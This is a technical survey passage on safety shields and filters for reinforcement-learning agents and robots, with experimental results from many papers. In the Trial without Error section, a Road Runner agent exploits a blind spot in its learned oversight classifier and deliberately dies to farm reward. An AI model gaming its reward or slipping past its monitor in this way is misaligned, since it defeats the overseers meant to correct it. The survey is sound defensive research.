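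Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is hard to improve on for a machine with two or three state variables and a good model. With more variables, the designer has to accept some unnecessary overrides, and the quality of the fallback controller matters more. One remedy is to use several fallback controllers. Hobbs and colleagues mention an aircraft collision-avoidance system that considers nine manoeuvres. A shield with several options can wait to act until only one of them still works.

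### Abrupt and gradual corrections

Simplex and model predictive shielding switch completely from one controller to the other. A car that follows another at the minimum permitted distance might accelerate under the policy, brake hard under the fallback controller, and then accelerate again. Hobbs and colleagues call this "chatter" and warn that it can wear out motors, disrupt onboard equipment and make passengers uncomfortable.

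The simplest way to reduce the number of switches between the two controllers is to delay returning control to the policy. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground, and other systems wait for a fixed time or for a person to return control. Each switch is still abrupt, however, and the policy has less time in control. The shield can also blend the two controllers' commands gradually as the machine approaches the edge of the safe region.

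A control barrier function corrects more smoothly than a switching shield but starts earlier. With the condition from the previous section and k = 0.5, the car at 20 metres per second would have to start slowing down 80 metres from the obstacle. If it were still going that fast at 60 metres, it would have to brake at half strength. A switching shield would not intervene until 50 metres, and would then brake fully. A larger k delays the barrier function's correction but makes it sharper.

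Shields based on safety values can also avoid a complete switch to a backup controller. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) use a learned safety value to protect a robot arm. When the shield rejects an action, it samples several alternatives, some from a policy trained for safety and some close to the original action. It executes the acceptable alternative nearest to the original. Overall, this worked better than executing the safety policy's first suggestion.

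Chuang and colleagues train a network to add a correction to the policy's action. An operator can adjust the strength of this correction without retraining. They tested it on a real robot hand that had to move objects, including a knife and a wineglass, into a long series of positions without dropping them. When a motion-capture system tracked the object, the correction reduced drops from 16 to 4, but the share of positions reached also fell, from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a wrist camera, drops fell from 88 to 46. The correction has no formal guarantee, but it works on a machine that is far too complex to compute an exact safety value for.

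## Predicting danger with learned models

Most of the shields described so far need someone to define failure precisely and to model how the machine moves. Neither is easy when a robot arm guided mainly by cameras has to carry a globe past a vase. However, a person can usually see when the vase is about to fall, and a neural network can learn to predict such failures from labelled examples. This makes shields possible for many more tasks, but a shield that relies on a wrong prediction may let the accident happen.

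### Imitating a human overseer

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch agents learn three Atari games and block catastrophic actions before they took effect. The games ran slowly enough for the person to react, and this stage lasted four and a half hours. The researchers chose one catastrophe per game:

- In *Pong*, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen.
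- In *Space Invaders*, the player must not shoot its own defensive barriers.
- In *Road Runner*, the player must not lose a life on the first level.

The researchers trained a classifier on a person's decisions to block or allow actions, and the classifier then took over from the person. They set a low threshold for blocking because a missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm.

Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the human and then the classifier oversaw them, agents caused none in *Pong* and *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, deaths still occurred, but the rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

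*Road Runner* also has a loophole. By dying at the right moment, the agent can repeat part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The classifier missed this, presumably because the position was unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the classifier, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001.

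The agent found the classifier's mistake by trial and error, because dying there earned it more reward. A classifier's accuracy on past data is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy against an agent that gets more reward when the classifier is wrong.

Penalties alone worked less well than blocking. An agent that was heavily penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them never stopped causing them. In *Pong*, this seems to be because the agent forgets what it has learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. This is another reason to leave the shield on after training.

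The main cost is human time:

total time = time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In *Pong*, the person had to watch for about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples). Catastrophes were frequent because the agent was still a beginner. A more careful agent might attempt one only every 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples would then take about 110 days of watching.

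### Safety critics and Recovery RL

In all three games, the agent could avoid the catastrophe at the last moment, so the classifier only had to recognise immediate danger. A fast-moving robot needs an earlier warning. A safety critic provides one by estimating how likely the agent is to fail later if it takes a given action now. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains such a critic in advance and uses it to restrict the actions of policies as they learn new tasks.

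Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, combine a safety critic with a recovery policy, which learns to choose the actions that the critic rates as least dangerous. They train the critic Q to bring its estimate for each recorded step closer to the target

c + (1 − c)·γ·Q(next state, next action)

where c is 1 in a failure state and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount below 1. In a failure state, the target is 1. In any other state, it is a slightly reduced version of the estimate for the next step. High estimates therefore spread backwards from failures to the actions that led to them.

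The shield executes the policy's action if

Q(state, action) ≤ ε

and otherwise lets the recovery policy act. In one navigation task, γ was 0.8 and ε was 0.3. If a crash is certain in five steps, the critic's value should be 0.8⁵ = 0.33, so the recovery policy takes over. If the crash is six steps away, the value is 0.26 and the policy keeps control. A 50% chance of a crash in two steps also has a value of about 0.32. A threshold of 0.3 therefore doesn't limit the probability of failure to 30%, because the value depends on both how likely a crash is and how soon it would happen. A larger γ gives an earlier warning, but if it is too large, the critic can no longer distinguish safe states from dangerous ones.

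The critic needs examples of failure before the agent starts. In a task where a simulated gripper had to lift one block without toppling others, the researchers supplied 20,000 recorded steps, including 363 violations. The method still worked well with 1,000 steps but did much worse with no prior data. Someone therefore has to cause failures deliberately under controlled conditions or find records of past ones.

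Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successful episodes to violations. Their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and about 3 times as high on a real surgical robot that used camera images to steer around obstacles. The robot test had only three runs per method. Their method has no formal safety guarantee.

In the block-lifting task, the recovery policy was already active in at least 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the failure. This measure may overstate the critic's accuracy, because it also counts a warning that came too late as a failure of the recovery policy. On the real robot, the recovery policy was not active in any of the violations, which suggests that the failures came mainly from the critic when it had to predict danger from images.

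### Sampling futures from a world model

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen next, usually in a compressed representation called a latent space. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use one to check a policy before each action:

1. The shield samples many possible futures from the world model, with the policy choosing the actions.
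2. It calculates the share of futures with no violation in the next n steps.
3. If that share is at least 1 − Δ, the policy acts. Otherwise a backup policy acts.

For example, if Δ is 0.1 and 200 futures are sampled, the backup policy takes over when more than 20 of them contain a violation. The designer must supply labels for unsafe states but doesn't have to model the environment.

A world model's errors build up over long predictions, so safety critics estimate the danger beyond the end of each sampled future. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) uses the same idea and trains a backup policy to minimise expected cost.

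Model predictive shielding simulates the backup policy to check that it can still avoid danger. This shield simulates the task policy instead, so it can detect danger without checking whether the backup policy can still avoid it.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove how many samples the shield needs. If the world model is perfect, the estimated probability is within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ when the number of samples m satisfies

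m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

To keep the error within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the shield must sample about 740 futures. With a learned model, it needs four times as many, and the model must also be accurate, because sampling more futures does not improve the model. In every state, the probability the model gives to any set of next states may be off by at most ε/n, the allowed error divided by the number of look-ahead steps. For a 20-step look-ahead, that is 0.25 percentage points.

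Another of their theorems gives the amount of data needed to ensure this accuracy when the model just counts outcomes. For a problem with 100 states and four actions, it requires about 15 billion trials of each action in a state. The bound is probably very pessimistic, but it makes the guarantee impractical to obtain for a video game. On a small set of Atari games, the method still led to fewer violations during training than other safety methods.

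### The parts of a latent safety filter

A latent safety filter learns a safety value from the world model in advance, so it doesn't have to sample many futures before each action. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested such filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The standard design has five parts:

- **Encoder:** It compresses camera images and other sensor readings into a list of numbers, the latent state z.
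- **World model:** It predicts the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action.
- **Failure classifier:** It gives each latent state a score l(z), which is negative for a failure. In the vase task, it learned from 1,286 failed runs and 1,714 safe ones.
- **Safety value:** V(z) estimates the lowest score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on.
- **Override rule:** The policy acts if V is above a threshold in the predicted next latent state. Otherwise a safety policy, learned together with V, takes over.

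The filter learns V by reinforcement learning inside the world model, using a discounted Hamilton–Jacobi recursion. The robot can therefore learn from thousands of simulated accidents without breaking a real vase. However, if the world model wrongly predicts that the vase will stay upright, V will be too high. In one vase-task example, a filter of this type intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover.

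### Adjusting the threshold during use

A safety filter can compensate for errors in V by raising its threshold when recent predictions have been too optimistic. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does this with a method called ACoFi. After each step, the filter compares the safety value it predicted for the action with an updated value based on the new observation. It records any overestimate and adds a margin to the threshold to cover most of these overestimates.

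Adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method for data that arrive over time, decides how many to cover. The designer chooses a target error rate α, and the filter updates its working rate αₜ after each step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ·(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ controls how fast αₜ adjusts. The next margin covers a fraction 1 − αₜ₊₁ of past overestimates. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which tends to widen the margin, and each success raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when there are four successes for every miss, so the long-run error rate is 20%.

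Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on the Level 2 Goal task from Safety-Gymnasium, with the Car robot and camera images instead of lidar. The results are averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the safety policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
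| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

Adjusting the threshold clearly reduced unsafe steps without much more use of the safety policy. But the table counts a step as unsafe when the learned safety value was negative, not when the robot touched a hazard, so the same network was used to run the filter and to evaluate it. With either type of filter, the robot also reached about 80% fewer goals.

The guarantee is that, in the long run, at most a share α of the filter's lower bounds on the next safety value are too high. This doesn't limit the number of collisions, because the safety value itself may be wrong and the bounds that are too high may all occur when the robot is closest to a hazard.

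### When the world model is confidently wrong

Cao and Bansal found a case where ACoFi reacts too late. They trained filters for a simulated car and then added a slippery patch on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The safety value was learned from a world model without the patch, so its successive estimates were consistent with one another but wrong. ACoFi detected no overestimates for several steps and didn't raise the threshold, and the car hit an obstacle.

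UNISafe, another filter, uses several networks that each predict the next latent state, and treats strong disagreement between their predictions as a sign of danger. On the slippery patch, the networks made the same wrong prediction, and the car crashed again.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the prediction error directly. At every step, their filter calculates the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new observation. It uses adaptive conformal inference to turn recent errors into a radius, then searches for the lowest safety value within that radius of the next predicted state. With a threshold of 0.15, the filter overrides the policy if a state within the radius has a value of 0.1, even if the predicted state has a value of 0.4. On the slippery patch, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

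They also tested the method on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. In 480 runs, the arm replayed recorded actions while a filter monitored it. Under normal conditions, all four filters prevented many failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many failures. When the world model received observations ten steps late, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

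The replays don't show whether the robot could have finished its task after an override. In the simulated vase task, the new filter left more episodes unfinished when the researchers disturbed the world model, because the policy had not learned to resume after an intervention. UNISafe had the fewest failures under those disturbances but often stalled the arm. The new filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the others, but it is still fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second.

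Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but the limit is loose with the settings they used on the real arm. In a run of 100 steps, it allows the error to exceed the radius in up to 62% of steps, and even that holds with only 75% probability. The proof also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts to intervene. Cao and Bansal state that their method has no formal safety guarantee, so the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

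### Information that the encoder discards

Better predictions don't help if the latent state omits information about the hazard. An encoder trained to predict the next latent state may discard a small obstacle because it has little effect on most predictions. If the encoder then gives a safe scene and a dangerous one the same latent state, the filter can't distinguish them.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how many safe actions a filter refuses in order to block hazardous ones. They group similar latent states and actions into cells. Suppose a cell contains 30 safe actions and one hazardous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 31 to prevent the hazard. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that lie in cells with at least one hazard. They prove that any filter that makes one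 decision per cell must refuse at least this share to block every hazard in the data. A trained classifier can do better by separating actions within a cell, but not if their latent states are identical.

In their simulated task, a ball moves through a maze that contains a block. The ball's position and speed come from sensors, but the block appears only in the camera image. An action is hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block, either during the action or while braking afterwards. The researchers compared three designs, all with the same planner:

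| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on top of the world model's latent state | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| The world model's own training | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| A separate encoder for safety | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The filter with the separate encoder performed best of the three. The planner reached as many goals with it as with no filter, while the share of episodes that ended in contact with a wall fell from 37% to 6%, and the share that ended in contact with the block fell from 11% to 1%. The other two filters had even fewer wall contacts, but they stopped the planner before it reached a goal in more than 60% of episodes.

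The researchers also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter that used the world model's latent state did not distinguish the two scenes in any pair. The filter with the separate encoder was correct on both scenes in 86% of the pairs.

Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold using conformal calibration. They took one hazardous action from each of 598 recorded episodes, scored each one for danger, and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. If a new hazardous action comes from the same distribution, the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 11 in 599, or just under 2%.

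All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall. The first accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, but its overall rate stayed low because it detected the more common wall hazards well. A bound on the overall rate can therefore hide a serious weakness to one kind of danger. The 2% also applies to each hazard separately, so with ten hazardous proposals in an episode, the risk of accepting at least one could be close to 20%. The bound may not hold in use, because the calibration data came from random actions, whereas a planner chooses its actions deliberately. The comparison covers only one simulated task and one world model.

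### One filter for several rules or robots

A filter trained to protect a vase may need retraining before it can protect a milk carton. Tabbara and colleagues built a language-conditioned filter, which takes its rule as a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". A large pretrained robot model combines this sentence with camera images and the arm's own sensor readings into one latent state, so the same scene can have different safety values under different rules.

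They compared this filter with a set of separate filters, one for each object, in 50 scenes per task:

| Task | Filter | Episodes with a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | None | 76% | 100% |
| | Separate filters | 56% | 54% |
| | Language-conditioned | 46% | 40% |
| Wiping a table | None | 84% | 62% |
| | Separate filters | 58% | 6.4% |
| | Language-conditioned | 72% | 6.4% |

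A single filter can therefore apply different rules, but not reliably. The collision rate in the block task was also 46% when the filter received the objects' exact positions and a coded version of the rule, so poor vision isn't the only problem. In a test where the arm moved directly towards a forbidden object, collisions rose from 26% with familiar objects to 52% with new ones. The method doesn't guarantee that the robot will obey the rule.

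A new rule also needs a definition of failure. The researchers trained the filter on failures calculated from distances in the simulator, but this method doesn't work for rules such as "don't spill the drink". They also tested whether eleven models that process both images and text could recognise failures instead. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, identified 95.2% of safe images but only 56.4% of failures, and two models found no failures at all. Newer models may do better, but a filter trained on such labels would learn to treat many accidents as safe.

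*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses one filter for robots with different bodies. A hand movement that is safe for one arm can make another arm's elbow hit an obstacle. The filter therefore represents a robot as a sequence with one entry for each moving part, containing that part's position, speed and relation to nearby objects. The same network can then process arms with different numbers of joints.

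The researchers trained the filter on four simulated two-armed robots and tested it on a fifth, rotating which robot was left out of training. Collisions fell from 64.1% of episodes to 39.8% on the training robots and 49.8% on the new one. Task success also fell, from 32.2% to 23.7% on the training robots and 29.4% on the new one. The hardest test was a robot with seven joints per arm, since the filter had trained only on arms with six. Its collision rate fell slightly, from 66.0% to 60.4%. On another new robot, the filter increased collisions from 51.6% to 56.0%.

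Filters trained on a single robot had a collision rate of 54.4% on the others, so training on four robots seems to help a little, though the difference is small compared with the variation between filters. CrossSafe has no formal guarantee either, and one check takes 73 milliseconds on the graphics processor used in the tests, while the simulated robots act every 40 milliseconds. The simulation can be paused during each check, but a real robot would need faster hardware or would have to act less often.

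## Sensor errors, hidden states and tampered observations

Even a shield with a perfect model of the machine depends on sensors to determine the machine's state. Its proof covers the state the sensors report, so it doesn't apply if the machine is actually in a different one.

### One wrong square

Suppose a robot moves along a row of five squares, and square 5 is water. The shield is correctly designed to block any step that would end in the water. The robot is on square 4, but its camera places it on square 3. When the policy proposes a step to the right, the shield calculates that the robot will end up on square 4, which is dry. It approves the step, and the robot falls into the water.

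A designer can prevent this if they know the camera is wrong by at most one square. A reading of 3 then means the robot is on square 2, 3 or 4. The shield blocks a step to the right because it would be fatal from square 4, even though it would be harmless from the other two.

The shield can use earlier readings to narrow down where the robot is. If the robot steps left, it must now be on square 1, 2 or 3. If the camera then reads 3 again, the robot must be on 2, 3 or 4. Only squares 2 and 3 fit both conditions, and a step to the right is safe from either, so the shield can allow it.

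### Tracking every possible state

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, build shields for agents that observe only part of their state. After each action, a program lists every state the agent could have reached and removes those that don't fit the new observation. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still be sure of avoiding failure afterwards, whichever listed state is the true one.

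The designer has to supply a model of which moves and observations are possible, but not how likely they are. If the only requirement is to avoid failure states, the model may include moves that never happen, as long as it includes every move that does.

In one test task, an agent crosses a grid with hidden traps. It starts on an unknown square, moves an uncertain distance, and observes only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or on an ordinary square. In one example, an unshielded agent moved south twice and hit a trap. A shield would have blocked the move, which was good from some of the squares the agent might have been on but risky from others.

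In another task, the agent has to escape a faster robot. It can see only nearby squares, but it can use a turn to scan the whole grid. At one point the shield blocked two directions because the other robot might have been close, and the agent scanned instead. Scanning can make more actions available afterwards.

Over 5,000 episodes, agents without a shield averaged 3,153 violations per task during learning and 1,023 afterwards, while agents with a shield had none. Giving an agent the list of possible states without the shield was not enough to prevent violations, because the list shows where the agent may be but not what its next action may cause. When Carr and colleagues switched the shield off abruptly during training, there were 502 violations after learning, compared with five when they phased it out gradually.

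As in the earlier gridworld tests, the shields had correct models, so zero violations were to be expected. The exponential growth described earlier makes larger grids a problem. In Carr and colleagues' 2025 follow-up on dividing a grid into parts, computing a single shield took 1 second for a trap grid with 37 states and 1 hour 45 minutes for one with 257 states. With 401 states, the program had not finished after almost 28 hours. Dividing that grid into four parts reduced the time to 27 minutes.

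### Conformal shielding

A camera makes it hard to list the observations that each state can produce, because the same position can look different in every image. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid modelling the images. They start with a neural network that estimates the state from an image and use conformal prediction to turn its single estimate into a set of possible states. A separate collection of labelled images determines how large the sets must be to satisfy

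probability that the set contains the true state ≥ 1 − α

where the designer chooses α. The shield then allows an action only if an ordinary shield would allow it in every state in the set.

Their case study is an aircraft that must follow the centre line of a taxiway, with a simulated wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. The researchers collected 5,500 camera images and used 15% of them to choose the size of the sets. The model has 15 states, which combine five positions across the taxiway with three headings. At each step the aircraft moves forward and can go straight or turn left or right. In the model, one command in ten results in a different movement, for example because of wind.

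Uncertainty about the heading alone can rule out every action. When the aircraft is at the far left of the taxiway, it must turn right if it points left, but if it already points right, another right turn rotates it too far, which also counts as a failure. If the set of possible states contains both headings, no action is acceptable in both.

Scarbro and colleagues tested coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5% in runs of up to 30 steps. The conformal shield generally reduced the probability of failure compared with a shield that used the network's single estimate. At 95% coverage, the aircraft rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with the single-estimate shield. Higher coverage reduced failures further but produced larger sets, and the aircraft got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs.

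The coverage guarantee has the same limits as the calibrated thresholds for latent safety filters. It holds on average over all images, and it applies to each image separately rather than to a whole run. If the errors were independent, a 30-step run at 95% coverage would have a 79% chance of including at least one image whose set missed the true state. At 99.5% coverage, the chance would be 14%.

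The calibration images may also be unrepresentative, because they came from a robot placed at random on the taxiway, whereas a shielded aircraft visits some positions more often than others. Scarbro and colleagues suggest repeating the calibration with images collected while the shield is running, but leave this to future work. They prove a limit on the probability of failure only for an aircraft that always perceives its state correctly and never gets stuck. Even that limit can be loose. If each permitted action may carry a risk of up to 10%, the limit over 30 steps is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

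The shield also grows exponentially with the number of states, because it needs an entry for every set the network might produce. With 15 states, there are up to 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 non-empty sets. Doubling both the number of positions and the number of headings would give 60 states and about 10¹⁸ sets. A program can avoid computing most of these entries by computing only those for sets that occur during operation.

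### Weighing likely and unlikely states

Both methods so far treat a state with a probability of one in ten thousand the same as one with a probability of one half. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, estimate how likely each state is. They use labelled data to calculate a range for the probability of each sensor reading in each state. These probabilities don't depend on how often the policy visits a state, so a change of policy doesn't invalidate them, though a change in the weather still can.

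In a small example, the shield starts with a probability of between 40% and 60% that the machine is in state 1 rather than state 2. The next reading occurs 70–90% of the time in state 1 and 20–40% of the time in state 2. The lowest probability of state 1 that fits these ranges is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%

and the highest is 87%. If an action is safe only in state 1 and the shield requires a 60% probability of safety, it blocks the action, because the true probability could be as low as 54%.

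The researchers compared this shield with several others on the taxiing task and a version of the trap grid, with 200 runs per setting. The table gives the results at each shield's safest setting:

| Information the shield uses | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Trap grid: failed | Trap grid: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| All readings, with single estimates of the probabilities | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
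| All readings, with sampled probabilities | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8% | 86% |
| All readings, with worst-case probabilities | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

The shield that uses worst-case probabilities balances safety and progress best on the taxiing task, but about one run still failed for every two completed safely. Its one-point advantage over sampling is too small to be meaningful. The 2022 method, which tracks every possible state, blocked almost every taxiing run from the first step because it found no set of states from which safety was certain.

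In a separate comparison that used the 2025 study's perception data, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and finished in 2%. The worst-case shield failed in 32%, got stuck in 46% and finished in 22%. Which is preferable depends on what happens when the machine gets stuck, since an aircraft can stop and call a person on a taxiway but not in the air.

These problems largely disappear when readings almost identify the state. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the cart safely completed 97–99% of runs with every shield that Scarbro and Mangal could run. The worst-case calculation was too slow for that task, which has 82 states. Its formal guarantee also weakens quickly over time. If every permitted action is at least 95% likely to be safe, the guaranteed probability of safety over 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

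### Readings that arrive late

A correct reading can still mislead a shield if it arrives late. The shield can correct for the delay relatively easily when an obstacle is stationary, by calculating how far the machine has moved since the reading. This is harder with a pedestrian, who may also have moved.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) extends the worst-case game to include a maximum delay. The shield starts from the last known state and computes every possible current state, given the commands the machine has carried out since then and anything its surroundings could have done. It allows an action only if the action is safe in all of those states.

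One test of a shield designed for delayed sensor readings used CARLA, a driving simulator, with steps of half a second. The model assumes that a pedestrian can move 1 metre per step, so if a reading is three steps old, the pedestrian may be 3 metres closer than it shows. With longer delays, the shield braked earlier and for longer. It also switched on and off several times in a single run, because the worst case it was designed for often didn't happen.

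There were no collisions in any scenario. The model overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking, which provided an extra margin. Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds with no delay, 9 seconds with a one-step delay and 119 seconds with a three-step delay. In the worst case, computing time grows exponentially with the delay. The guarantee depends on the assumed maximum delay being correct, so a network fault that delays a reading by four steps can cause a shield designed for three to fail.

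### Tampered observations

Sensor noise is usually unrelated to what the agent is about to do, whereas an attacker can choose which error to introduce and when, so that it does the most harm. Research on robust training usually assumes that the attacker can change each number in the observation by at most a fixed amount ε at every step. The attacker changes only the agent's observations, not the physical world.

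*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) compares methods that add a robustness term to the training objective. One method penalises the policy if a permitted change to the observation would greatly alter its action probabilities. The paper proposes a constraint instead, requiring the reward under the worst permitted attack to stay above a chosen level. A Lagrangian method adjusts the weight on robustness during training.

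Robust training therefore protects the policy's reward against changes of up to ε. It doesn't guarantee protection against larger changes, such as removing an obstacle from the image. It also doesn't necessarily prevent accidents, because a policy can keep most of its reward under attack and still collide more often if the reward doesn't account for collisions.

The theoretical limits on lost reward can also be very loose. One bound from Andam and colleagues multiplies the average change in action probabilities by 2R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the discount factor. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 20,000, so an average change of just 1% allows a loss of 200, which is the largest loss possible.

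Making the policy robust does not correct the shield's input. Suppose a moving robot needs 2 metres to stop and a pillar is 1.8 metres away, but an attacker makes the distance sensor read 2.3 metres. The policy continues towards the pillar, and a shield that uses the same sensor allows this, although a collision is already certain.

If a policy and its shield rely on the same sensor readings, one bad reading can make both fail, which can remove much of the shield's benefit. Suppose the policy chooses a dangerous action in 1% of situations and the shield misses 1% of dangerous actions. If these errors are independent, both fail in 0.01% of situations. If the same bad reading causes both errors, they can fail together in up to 1%. Testing a shielded policy with perfect sensor readings can't reveal this problem.

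### Wider margins and separate sensors

One remedy is for the shield to assume the most dangerous state that fits the reading. Suppose the robot's distance sensor can be wrong by 0.3 metres and its speed sensor by 0.2 metres per second, whether through noise or tampering. At a reported speed of 2 metres per second, the true speed may be 2.2, and the robot would need 2.42 metres to stop. The shield must keep a reported distance of at least 2.72 metres, instead of the 2 metres needed with accurate sensors. At a reported speed of 0.5 metres per second, the minimum rises from 12.5 centimetres to about 55. The extra margin is smaller at low speed, but it matters more there because it can keep a slow robot out of narrow gaps that it could pass through safely.

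The loss of performance can be small when the safety margin depends on the situation. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) train a network to estimate which true states could explain a camera system's output in different weather. The car's controller then acts on the riskiest of these states, such as the shortest plausible distance to the car ahead. The correction prevented a safety violation in 33 of 45 simulated driving scenarios where the uncorrected system had violated a safety rule. Journeys in the corrected scenarios took 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the correction failed in the other 12 because the estimated set didn't always contain the true state. Because the uncorrected system had failed in all 45 scenarios, the results don't show how much the correction would slow down ordinary driving.

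A margin can't compensate for an obstacle that the sensor misses completely. For that, the shield needs a second source of information, such as radar alongside the policy's camera. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 2% of clear situations, independently of the other. The designer can choose between two rules:

| The shield brakes when | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
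|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 4% |
| Both sensors report an obstacle | 2% | 0.04% |

The first rule is much safer but doubles the number of unnecessary stops. Its advantage depends on the errors being independent. Two cameras can both fail in fog, and an attacker with access to the machine's internal network may be able to alter both signals. The shield in the *Seaquest* experiment used the simulator as its separate source, and the simulator was never wrong.

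## What overriding does to learning

A reinforcement learning algorithm improves a policy using records of the state, action, reward and next state at each step. With a shield, the policy may propose one action while the machine carries out another, so the designer has to decide which of the two to credit with the result. This decision affects how well the policy learns and how often it still needs the shield afterwards.

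### Which action gets the credit

Suppose a robot in front of a pillar can go straight or turn. Going straight would cause a collision, so the shield replaces it with a turn, which earns a reward of 1. The learning algorithm keeps an estimate of each action's value. Both estimates start at 0, and each update moves one of them halfway towards the latest reward. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record an override. If the penalty, where there is one, is 2, they have the following effects:

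| What the algorithm records | "Straight" after one override | "Turn" after one override | Final estimates if the robot keeps trying both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | 0.5 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| The executed action | 0 | 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| The proposed action, with a penalty | −0.5 | 0 | −1 and 1 |
| The proposed action with a penalty, and the executed action | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 and 1 |

If the learning algorithm credits the reward to the proposed action, the estimated value of going straight rises after the shield first replaces it with a turn, so the robot proposes it again. In the long run, going straight and turning have equal estimated values, because both proposals lead to the same turn. The policy then has no reason to prefer turning, which does no harm as long as the shield stays on.

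Crediting the executed action gives a correct estimate for turning but provides no information about going straight. That is enough here because the estimate for going straight stays at 0. If that estimate had started at 3, the policy would keep proposing to go straight, and the overrides would never correct the estimate.

A penalty makes the policy prefer the safe action. The fourth option also produces two updates from one step. Alshiekh and colleagues extend this to agents that rank several actions. If an agent ranks three actions and all of them are unsafe, it can update its estimates for those three and for the action the shield chose instead. This may be one reason their shielded gridworld agents learned faster.

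The best action to learn from also depends on the learning algorithm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic, the network that estimates how good an action is, on the executed action and not only on the proposed one. This suits off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that any policy chose. PPO is on-policy, so it assumes that its current policy chose the recorded actions. If the policy proposes going straight 95% of the time but every recorded action is a turn, that assumption is badly wrong.

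### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues tested these options on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent has to balance a pendulum upright. In the other, it has to hold a quadrotor, which can move only in a vertical plane, at a fixed point despite random disturbances. For each task, they computed one region in which the machine can stay safe and used it for all three kinds of shield, so the differences in results come from how the shield changes the action, not from how it predicts danger.

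The experiments covered five algorithms, each trained with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. Two were versions of PPO, one for continuous actions and one for a fixed list of actions. The other three were off-policy: TD3 (a successor to DDPG), soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep Q-learning.

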